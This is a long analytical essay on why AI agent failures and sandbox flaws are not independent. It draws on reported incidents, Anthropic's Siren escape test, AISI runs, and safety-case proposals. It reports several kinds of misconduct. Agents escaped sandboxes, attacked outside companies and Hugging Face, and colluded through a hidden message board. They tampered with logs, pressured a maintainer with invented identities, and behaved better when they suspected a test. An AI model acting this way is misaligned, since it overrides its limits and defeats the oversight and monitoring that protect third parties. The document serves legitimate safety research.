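The models still had their safety training, but few other safeguards kept them from reaching real systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It says it should also have had explicit limits in the prompt, a check that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run.

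The misunderstanding looks like a shared cause. It left the network open and made the prompt false, and the false prompt gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. If Anthropic had known the network was open, it could have closed it or corrected the prompt.

A model in a sealed sandbox can't reach a real system, so the rate at which models attack real systems in tests already reflects how rarely sandboxes are misconfigured. An analyst who missed this link might multiply that rate by the rate of misconfigured sandboxes. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 has an open network and the model attacks a real system in 1 in 10 of those. An open network and an attack then occur together in 1 run in 10,000, which is also the model's overall failure rate. Multiplying that rate by 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 10 million, which counts the rarity of an open network twice and is too low by a factor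 of 1,000 (M = 1,000).

Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators partly remove the shared cause. A prompt should now give an instruction, such as not to access the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet access. The instruction still applies if someone leaves the network open by mistake, which is when the claim would be false and accurate information would matter most.

### How the models responded to real targets

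The false prompt can't explain everything, because the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | How it interpreted the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analysed in depth | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Continued the attack and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data |
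| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model | Treated real systems as simulated for most of the run | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real, so a belief that everything was simulated can't explain the attack. The company shared a name with the fictional target, and the model treated being able to reach the company as a sign that the company was in scope. The open network therefore both allowed the attack and helped cause it, as in a context-triggered failure. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear limits in the prompt might have prevented this incident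 even with the network open.

For Mythos 5, the false prompt seems to have been more of an excuse than a cause. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

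Another incident suggests that Mythos 5 can fail without a misconfigured network. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The model had internet access by design.

The research model is the only one known to have stopped because its target was real. In July, Anthropic said this was consistent with newer models responding better, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from three incidents. In Anthropic's later reruns, the model continued the attack from most starting points, so it may have originally stopped by luck.

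Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to estimate how often models would behave this way. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These are the closest available figures to P(F given C), the failure rate when the hazard is present. They may not apply to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. But if the true figure is near 30%, safety in such a test depends almost entirely on keeping the network closed.

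Monitoring can be a second protection if it doesn't repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Like the AI reviewers that relied on the same out-of-date data, the monitor and the model failed for the same reason. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours in its tests.

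### One contractor for several laboratories

The seven runs in the four incidents were not independent failures. Four were attempts at the same exercise against the same company, and all seven took place in environments from one contractor. The runs show that a model failure and a deployment hazard can occur together, but they are weak evidence of how often a sandbox from another source would be open.

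Irregular also tests models for other laboratories, including OpenAI. If several laboratories use the same environment, a mistake in it or in the contractor's explanation of it could expose all their models around the same time. Good results from two laboratories would also be weaker evidence than they appear if both used the same faulty test.

According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI says that other incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face breach. Events can be statistically dependent even if neither led to the other.

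Correcting one of the contractor's environments can also protect every laboratory that uses it, but only if someone finds the fault. One of Anthropic's incidents dates from January, so the problem went unnoticed for about six months. As in a nuclear fuel plant, the longer a fault lasts, the more likely a second one is to coincide with it. Anthropic now requires evaluators to verify the network settings before every test.

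### How OpenAI's agents opened the network

The OpenAI agents created the hazard themselves. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Most of the agents were copies of an experimental, research-only model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI relied on several protections. Each agent had its own isolated workspace with no direct internet access. Agents got software from an internal package server so they wouldn't have to contact public sites. Monitoring tools were supposed to alert staff to suspicious activity, and staff could stop the tests.

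Agents got around two of these protections through the package server. They exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet, and they used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents had separate workspaces but weren't independent, because all of them could reach the same server.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The internet route they used was a model-made hazard.

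The breach followed several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages on the package server and used it to reach the internet | An internal team observed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
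| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server, which they had already taken control of | Staff took it offline, then rebuilt it with some routes blocked |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

By the time tests resumed on 7 July, an open route to the internet was no longer unlikely. Under the nuclear rule, an analyst would have had to treat it as part of normal operation and look for other protections. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

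OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### How unsolvable tasks and flawed training contributed

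Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI found that the never-solved tasks were a major reason agents began probing the sandbox.

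Two of Anthropic's July incidents also began when a model had trouble reaching its intended target. A faulty exercise can therefore both make a model failure more likely and leave the network open. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution.

Training also appears to have contributed. The research model had trained while the earlier message board and internet route were available. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on. So a flaw in one environment could make the model more likely to fail later in another.

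Anthropic tested a similar explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, whereas it had misbehaved less before this training. If a company builds its training and test environments with the same tools and under the same time pressure, it may make similar mistakes in both. The models most inclined to look for a way out of a sandbox could then be tested in the sandboxes most likely to have security flaws.

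### Why 1,200 runs were not 1,200 trials

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

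Analysts often estimate a failure rate by counting each run as a separate trial. That works only if one run's outcome doesn't affect another's. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, then n runs give only as much information about the average failure rate as a smaller number of independent runs:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For 1,200 runs, the effective number of independent runs is about 92 if the correlation is 0.01 and 2 if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for these agents, but METR's findings suggest that it was high. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

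The overall rate was far lower. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 3.5% took part. An agent already on the board was therefore at least 25 times as likely to join as one picked at random. The board may not have caused the whole difference, because agents usually found it while looking for ways to cheat, and those who found it may already have been more willing to attack. But agents also shared stolen credentials and working methods, so one agent's success made it easier for the next to succeed.

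Some agents ruined their own chances of completing a task so that they could gain information for the other agents. A tally of separate trials would count such a run as a failed attempt, even though it might have made a breach elsewhere more likely.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended. OpenAI wasn't running that check, but METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Even without a message board, agents with the same false belief might have made similar choices.

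METR's figures are uncertain because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. METR also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

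The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. METR found that agents had tampered with about 7% of those it reviewed, in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records. Either way, a log protects against an agent's errors only to the extent that the agent can't alter it.

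### Whether to blame the environment or the model

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It now thinks both its operations and the models were at fault, and says it shouldn't have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The facts support this, since the models used a connection that was already open.

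OpenAI's case fits this reading less well. In its public summary, OpenAI calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Its technical report describes a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But these conditions were linked, because agents could become more likely to use the message board as their tasks got harder and they worked for longer. Multiplying the three conditions' separate probabilities would therefore have made the combination look rarer than it was.

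Alternatively, a capable agent may search for weak points, in which case an analyst can't treat flaws in the environment as chance events. Suppose a sandbox depends on 200 services and settings, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that leads outside. An agent that uses one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of encountering a flaw, but an agent that can test all 200 and recognise any flaw has an 18% chance of finding at least one. If agents share what they find, they can all use a flaw that any one of them discovers.

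Events after 5 July support this view. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the package server, but agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming. They later exploited another previously unknown flaw in the server. Anthropic's review of its own internal tests provides weaker evidence. It found that models used various misconfigurations without compromising any outside system, but it found no case of a model breaking through a working sandbox.

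Agents don't always find a flaw they can exploit, however. During the period METR studied, OpenAI's agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, despite a large joint effort. Better environments also help. OpenAI might have prevented the breach by removing tasks that nobody had solved, by keeping agents from sharing a server, or by stopping the tests in June.

Both readings are therefore partly right, but they support different calculations. A misconfiguration rate may be a reasonable estimate of P(C) for a model that does routine work and doesn't probe its surroundings. For an agent with a hacking task, a large budget and no classifiers, it is safer to assume it will find any flaw in the first barrier, and to ask whether a second barrier would still contain it.

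OpenAI now plans to have two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, along with several kinds of monitoring. It calls these controls independent, but separate controls can still share a weakness. On 19 July, agents gained access to a store of OpenAI's credentials, including some for its security monitoring tool. Access to a store like that can weaken both containment and monitoring, even if different teams run them. To establish that the new layers are independent, OpenAI would have to show that defeating one doesn't make the other easier to defeat.

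## Tests that put models in deliberately unsafe settings

If analysts can't assume that a model failure and a context hazard are independent, they can create the hazard on purpose and count how often the model fails. In the cargo-fire example, they would test the extinguisher while a fire burns around its wiring. For an AI agent, they might leave a way out of the sandbox and put something useful outside it. The share of runs that fail estimates P(F given C) directly. Multiplying that share by P(C), the hazard's rate, estimates the probability that both occur, without any assumption about M.

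Testers can measure some failures only in deliberately unsafe settings. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't misuse a password stored outside it, so even a million runs without that failure wouldn't show what the agent would do in a flawed sandbox.

### Why 300 trials can replace 30,000

Creating the hazard also makes testing much cheaper. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is

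(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who see no failures can't conclude that p is zero, but they can rule out values of p so high that a clean record would have been unlikely. The usual standard, 95% confidence, rules out any value that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

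p ≈ 3/n

Suppose the hazard and a model failure must occur together in no more than 1 in 10,000 runs. If the hazard appears only by chance, testers need about 30,000 runs in which the two never occur together. If they know that the hazard is present in 1 run in 100, they only have to show that the model fails in at most 1 in 100 of those runs, since 1/100 × 1/100 is 1 in 10,000. That takes about 300 runs with the hazard present and no failures.

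If P(C) is right, testers lose nothing by creating the hazard themselves. About 300 of the 30,000 ordinary runs would have contained the hazard, and only those could have produced the joint event, so testers can skip the other 29,700.

But if the hazard is really present in 1 run in 20, the same 300 clean runs support a bound of only 1 in 2,000. Testers can estimate P(C) separately, without running a model, by inspecting sandboxes. If they inspect 300 randomly chosen sandboxes and correctly find no flaws, P(C) is at most about 1 in 100. But each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the analyst can be only 90% confident that both hold. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 370 runs and 370 inspections.

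If the model fails once in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 4.7/n, so testers need about 475 runs to support the claim that 300 runs without a failure would have supported.

### How Anthropic built Siren

On 24 November 2026, Anthropic published a test that puts its Claude models in deliberately unsafe settings. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving the models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. Anthropic now runs the test on new Claude models before deployment.

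Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains how the researchers built more than 1,700 scenarios from 26 sandboxes, which ranged from light separation between programs to complete virtual machines. Each sandbox had a configuration error or a publicly known vulnerability. The researchers chose flaws that were easy to find because they wanted to test whether a model would use a way out, not whether it had the skill to find one.

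The researchers gave the model ordinary system administration tasks, some of which it could not finish without leaving its environment. As bait, they placed an important file, a login credential or an imitation of an internet service outside that environment. They also added text that made leaving more tempting, for example by urging a thorough search or stressing a deadline. None of this text gave the model permission to leave. Anthropic used Claude to write and test the texts, and AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or that authorised an escape.

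The flawed sandbox sat inside a second one with no outside connection, so an agent that escaped the flawed one couldn't damage anything real. Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards it builds into its products, to measure the models' own behaviour.

### Three possible definitions of failure

Anthropic recorded whether the model looked or tried to reach outside the sandbox and whether it used what it found there. It also recorded misaligned use, which it defines as use that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow.

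Its four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They went on to misaligned use in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case in which an agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, having concluded that its task allows this. The researchers interpret this as the model prioritizing its task over security.

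Which outcome counts as the model failure depends on what the safety analysis requires. If the files outside are medical records, looking at them may already be harmful. If they are public manuals next to an administrator's password, the harm might begin only when the agent uses the password. For the recent models, the choice between the two definitions changes P(F given C) by a factor of at least 13.

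Suppose 1 sandbox in 1,000 (an invented figure) has a flaw like the ones in Siren. With a misuse rate of 1.6%, misuse through such a flaw would occur in at most 1.6 runs in 100,000. If even looking outside the sandbox is unacceptable, the figure is up to 32 runs in 100,000. For Mythos 5, misuse alone would reach about 26 runs in 100,000.

These products assume that every flawed sandbox is as tempting as Siren's, which is unlikely. Anthropic says its rates don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

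### Rules, reporting tools and command checks

Anthropic also used Siren to test how much simple precautions help. It added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's standing instructions. The rules banned actions such as reading the host machine's files or using credentials unrelated to the task, and required the model to stop and report if it lacked something it needed.

With the rules in place, the models reached outside 68% to 96% less often. The recent ones reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, according to Anthropic's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reproduces. Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter of scenarios. Since its rate fell by at least 68%, it must have reached outside in roughly three-quarters of scenarios or more without the rules.

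A tool for reporting flaws to the people who run the sandbox lowered the rate at which models reached outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. Anthropic then added a second tool that showed whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. The tools may have helped because they let a model report an obstacle instead of going around it.

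The remaining precaution was auto mode, a feature that checks an agent's commands before they run. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the precautions together reduced misaligned use to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic measured the combined effect of the precautions instead of multiplying their separate reductions. That was the right choice, because the precautions may not fail independently. A model whose reasoning gets around the written rules might also choose a command that looks legitimate enough to pass the checker.

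Anthropic says these measures can't replace a correctly configured sandbox. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) adds that the company's documentation for managed agents warns customers not to treat the model's behaviour as a security control.

### The UK runs on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created a more dangerous setting in July 2026, though it was measuring models' hacking skill, not how often they overstep their task. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated computer networks. It left the internet open so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers.

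In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's counts imply the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall rate of 8% depends heavily on how many of the runs AISI gave to Mythos 5. The other five models had no failures, but that is weak evidence because they averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

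In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who maintained it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI had also misconfigured the task instructions in some runs, so the agents wrongly believed there was no solution within the intended limits. This made the task harder and may have pushed the agents towards other routes. It can't fully explain their behaviour, because in some runs agents took such routes even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

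AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the agents' behavior "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. An analysis that required agents to stay within the exercise would count all ten runs as model failures, but one that required only obedience to written instructions might not.

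AISI has since decided that it must justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. These changes should make its tests safer, but they will also make P(F given C) harder to observe on the real internet, because the hazard will rarely be present.

### What 26 sandboxes can show

The rule of 3/n requires independent trials, which neither test had. In the UK runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents and instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. If the 43 Mythos 5 runs had been independent, 9 failures would put the model's failure rate between about 11% and 35%. Because some runs influenced others, the real uncertainty is greater.

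Siren's scenarios are related because they share sandboxes. With about 65 scenarios per sandbox, a model that overlooks or mistrusts one way out may leave it alone in all 65. Let m be the number of scenarios per sandbox and ρ the correlation between results from the same sandbox. Statisticians then use a version of the earlier formula for correlated runs:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

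Nobody has published ρ for Siren. The table shows how much it matters for a model with no failures in 1,700 scenarios.

| Correlation within a sandbox | Effective number of trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | About 230 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | About 50 | 6% |
| 1 | 26 | 11% |

Zero misuse with the combined precautions is encouraging, but if the correlation is 0.5, it doesn't rule out a misuse rate of several per cent in sandboxes that Anthropic didn't build. Scenarios may also be related because they share a task or a tempting phrase, which would reduce the effective sample size further.

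More runs in the same sandboxes wouldn't help much. In the last row, a million runs would still count as 26 independent runs. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore build more kinds of sandbox and run fewer scenarios in each. They could also publish results for each sandbox so that others can estimate the correlation.

Anthropic had the same problem with an older set of tests, whose scenarios tempted models to commit blackmail or frame someone for a crime. In its documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company declined to report full results, partly because the set consisted of many similar versions of three core scenarios.

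### Flaws that the testers chose

A test estimates the failure rate for the hazard the testers created, which may differ from the rate for the hazards a model will meet. For both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the rate of severely harmful actions in its simulation of the Mythos 5 breach was roughly two to three times the rate of misaligned use in Siren. The two tests define failure differently, but an analyst who applied either rate to the other setting could be wrong by a similar factor.

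Small details of a scenario can also affect how models behave. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that Anthropic tried removing parts of the tempting text, and that phrases about searching widely may have encouraged models to go outside the sandbox. If so, an office whose staff often write "look everywhere" in requests might see a higher failure rate than one whose staff don't, even with identical sandboxes.

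Testers often look for scenarios that produce bad behaviour, which raises the measured rate. In Anthropic's earlier *agentic misalignment* study, researchers searched for situations in which models would do harm despite a harmless request, and deliberately left the models no harmless way to reach their goals. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but the resulting rate applies to the situations the search found, not to the average dangerous situation.

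Siren's flaws are easier to find than many real ones, and this could bias the result in either direction. For a flaw that already exists, the probability of misuse has two parts:

P(model finds the flaw) × P(model misuses what is outside, given that it found the flaw)

Siren makes the first part large to measure the second. Using Siren's rate alone would overstate the risk for a weak model and an obscure flaw, since the model would rarely notice the way out.

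The separation also shows why better behaviour may not reduce risk as much as it seems to. Suppose an older model finds 5% of obscure flaws and misuses 25.8% of those it finds, so it misuses about 1.3% of all the flaws. If a newer model finds 50% and misuses 1.6% of those, it misuses 0.8% of the total. The overall risk falls by little more than a third, even though the misuse rate falls sixteenfold. The shares of flaws found are invented, but Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes and are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal.

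Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because the two parts can be dependent. Any agent can find an obvious flaw by accident, but one that finds an obscure flaw has probably been looking for a way out and may be more willing than average to use it. A misuse rate estimated from obvious flaws would then be too low for obscure ones.

A set of test hazards should also include false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, examines breaches that involved false claims of no internet access.

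### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so, according to documentation quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. If that pattern holds, P(F given C) is lower in tests than in real work.

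In Siren, models often suspected they were being tested. The four recent models mentioned the possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. The models that misbehaved least were also the most suspicious. Anthropic says it can't tell whether suspicion makes them misbehave less or whether training produces both traits.

The spoken suspicion could explain only part of the newer models' improvement, which would still be considerable without it. The least favourable figures for a recent model are a misuse rate of 1.6% and suspicion in 67% of scenarios. If all the misuse happened in the other 33%, the misuse rate in those scenarios would be 1.6/33, or just under 5%. Mythos 5.1's overall rate is 12.7%, and if suspicion makes models behave better, its rate without suspicion must be at least that high.

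That reasoning fails if models suspect a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic thought likely for Haiku 4.5. If a model took only 5% of the scenarios to be real, and all its misuse happened in those, an overall rate of 1.6% would mean a rate of 32% in the scenarios it took to be real, which is worse than Mythos 5's result. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but the test results alone can't rule it out.

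Siren could also overstate the danger, if models typically behave worse when they think a situation is not real. A model that thinks nothing real is at stake has less reason to hold back. In *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly says that other experiments at Anthropic unexpectedly found that Claude may respect limits better when it takes a situation to be real. This fits the breach simulation, where the newer models did harm only after recognising that it was a simulation.

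Test designers can try to remove clues that a model is being tested, but that is hard. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how the institute put OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model with that much information could easily guess that it was being tested.

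Using real targets doesn't answer the question either. AISI's agents were acting on the live internet in July, but AISI can't be certain when the agents understood this or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. It would also be irresponsible to repeat those runs 300 times to get a better estimate.

### New versions and new ways out

A measured rate of misaligned use applies only to the model version tested. The rate fell with each new version of Mythos. Infobae reports that Anthropic attributes part of the fall to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. Without a full explanation, nobody can be confident that the next version will keep the rate low.

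Training can also improve a model's test results more than its behaviour elsewhere, particularly if the training examples resemble the test. A company that uses the same 26 sandboxes to choose its training and to measure the result would have trouble noticing this difference. It could reserve some sandboxes for the final measurement.

Changing the instructions matters as much as changing the model. If a customer leaves out Anthropic's six rules, their agent may reach outside many times as often as the one Anthropic tested with them. The analyst therefore has to repeat the 300 trials for each combination of model, instructions and tools they want to rely on. AISI had a related problem in its July runs. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

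New model versions can also change P(C). Darya Kaviani told *Wired* that models will keep getting better at finding flaws nobody knew about, even as companies strengthen their systems. A sandbox flaw that no model can find does no harm, but once a new version can find it, the sandbox becomes a context hazard even though nobody has changed its settings. Estimates of P(C) based on the previous year's inspections would then be too low.

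For a model that can make its own way out, the analyst has to add a second term to the probability of the joint event:

P(C) × P(F given C) + P(no C) × P(model creates C and then fails)

In the first term, C is a hazard that exists before the run starts. Tests like Siren measure only P(F given C), because the testers provide the way out. Suppose P(C) and P(F given C) are both 1 in 100, so the first term meets the target of 1 in 10,000. If the model also opens a way out of 1 in 1,000 sound sandboxes and then does harm, the total is about 1 in 900, eleven times the target.

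Planting flaws can't help estimate the second term, which depends on what the model does when the sandbox has no flaws. Showing that this term is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs in sound sandboxes without a failure, which is as many runs as the method was meant to avoid.

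## Safety cases that separate the model from its use

A developer that has tested its model still has to combine the results with evidence about where the model will run. In older industries, engineers do this in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

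An AI developer often can't specify the context in which its model will be used, because other companies will build thousands of products on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should explain why their systems are safe enough, but it doesn't count the companies that build products on those models as developers, even though they create or prevent many of the context hazards. One party therefore argues about the model and another about its surroundings, and both can easily fail to check whether model failures and context hazards are independent.

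### Anthropic's cap on damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do, which it calls the "blast radius". Anthropic says training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the blast radius grows as agents become more capable and get more access.

Multiplying these two components can go wrong in the same way as multiplying P(F) and P(C). The expected damage per task is

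P(F) × (average damage when the model fails)

and the tasks where the model fails may not be typical. Suppose a failure would cost $100 in 99 tasks out of 100 and $100,000 in the other one, so the average is about $1,100. If the agent fails in 1 task in 1,000, multiplying the averages gives an expected cost of about $1.10 per task. If all the failures happen in the high-access tasks, the true figure is $100.

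Anthropic's main answer is to cap the damage. If no task can do more than $1,000 of damage, the expected cost is at most $1 per task, however the failures are distributed, so the analysis doesn't have to assume that failures and damage are independent. Anthropic sets the cap with sandboxes and limits on network access, and it advises companies to design these before they try to steer the model's behaviour. A password that never enters the sandbox can't be leaked from it by a careless user, an attacker or the model.

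The calculation still needs a failure rate from the setting where the agent will work. On a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when an attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise, an employee deceived by a colleague gave Claude harmful instructions, and Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have done the same, so an analyst might not call this a model failure. Even so, the probability of failure depends heavily on who can reach the model and how often they can try.

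Anthropic also links its protections deliberately. It says a company can relax its oversight when the agent has a tight boundary, and must rely more on the model's own safeguards when no boundary is available. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it makes oversight weakest where the company believes the boundary is strong. If that boundary has an unnoticed flaw, probably nobody is watching the agent either.

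Containment can also weaken monitoring directly. Anthropic ran its Cowork product inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and found that customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic says its layers should overlap and complement each other, but it doesn't claim they are independent. The cap can also fail. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up, and the parts that broke were the ones the company had written itself. An analyst has years of evidence about the widely used software but little about the custom parts.

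### OpenAI's layers for training runs

OpenAI made its proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in September, after its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. The proposal says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because the new complexity at each level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

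卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the three technical parts of the documentation. Alignment training should make misbehaviour less likely, containment should limit what the model can reach, and monitoring should catch misbehaviour that the other two don't prevent. A second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

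OpenAI had described the same three safeguards as "reinforcing" in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI doesn't multiply their failure rates, but its argument still assumes some independence, because adding layers helps only to the extent that they don't all fail together.

Some of the guidelines protect that independence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the automated graders used in training should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing it down, and alignment training would then have disabled the monitoring. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that a misbehaving model can't remove the evidence.

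Monitoring also depends on the model it monitors, which is a harder problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a monitor works better when a model states its intention to cheat than when it leaves this out. A training flaw that made a model deceptive could also make it less open in its reasoning. The same flaw would then cause both the misbehaviour and the monitor's failure to detect it. Help Net Security adds that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Language models often share errors, so this could introduce another shared cause of failure.

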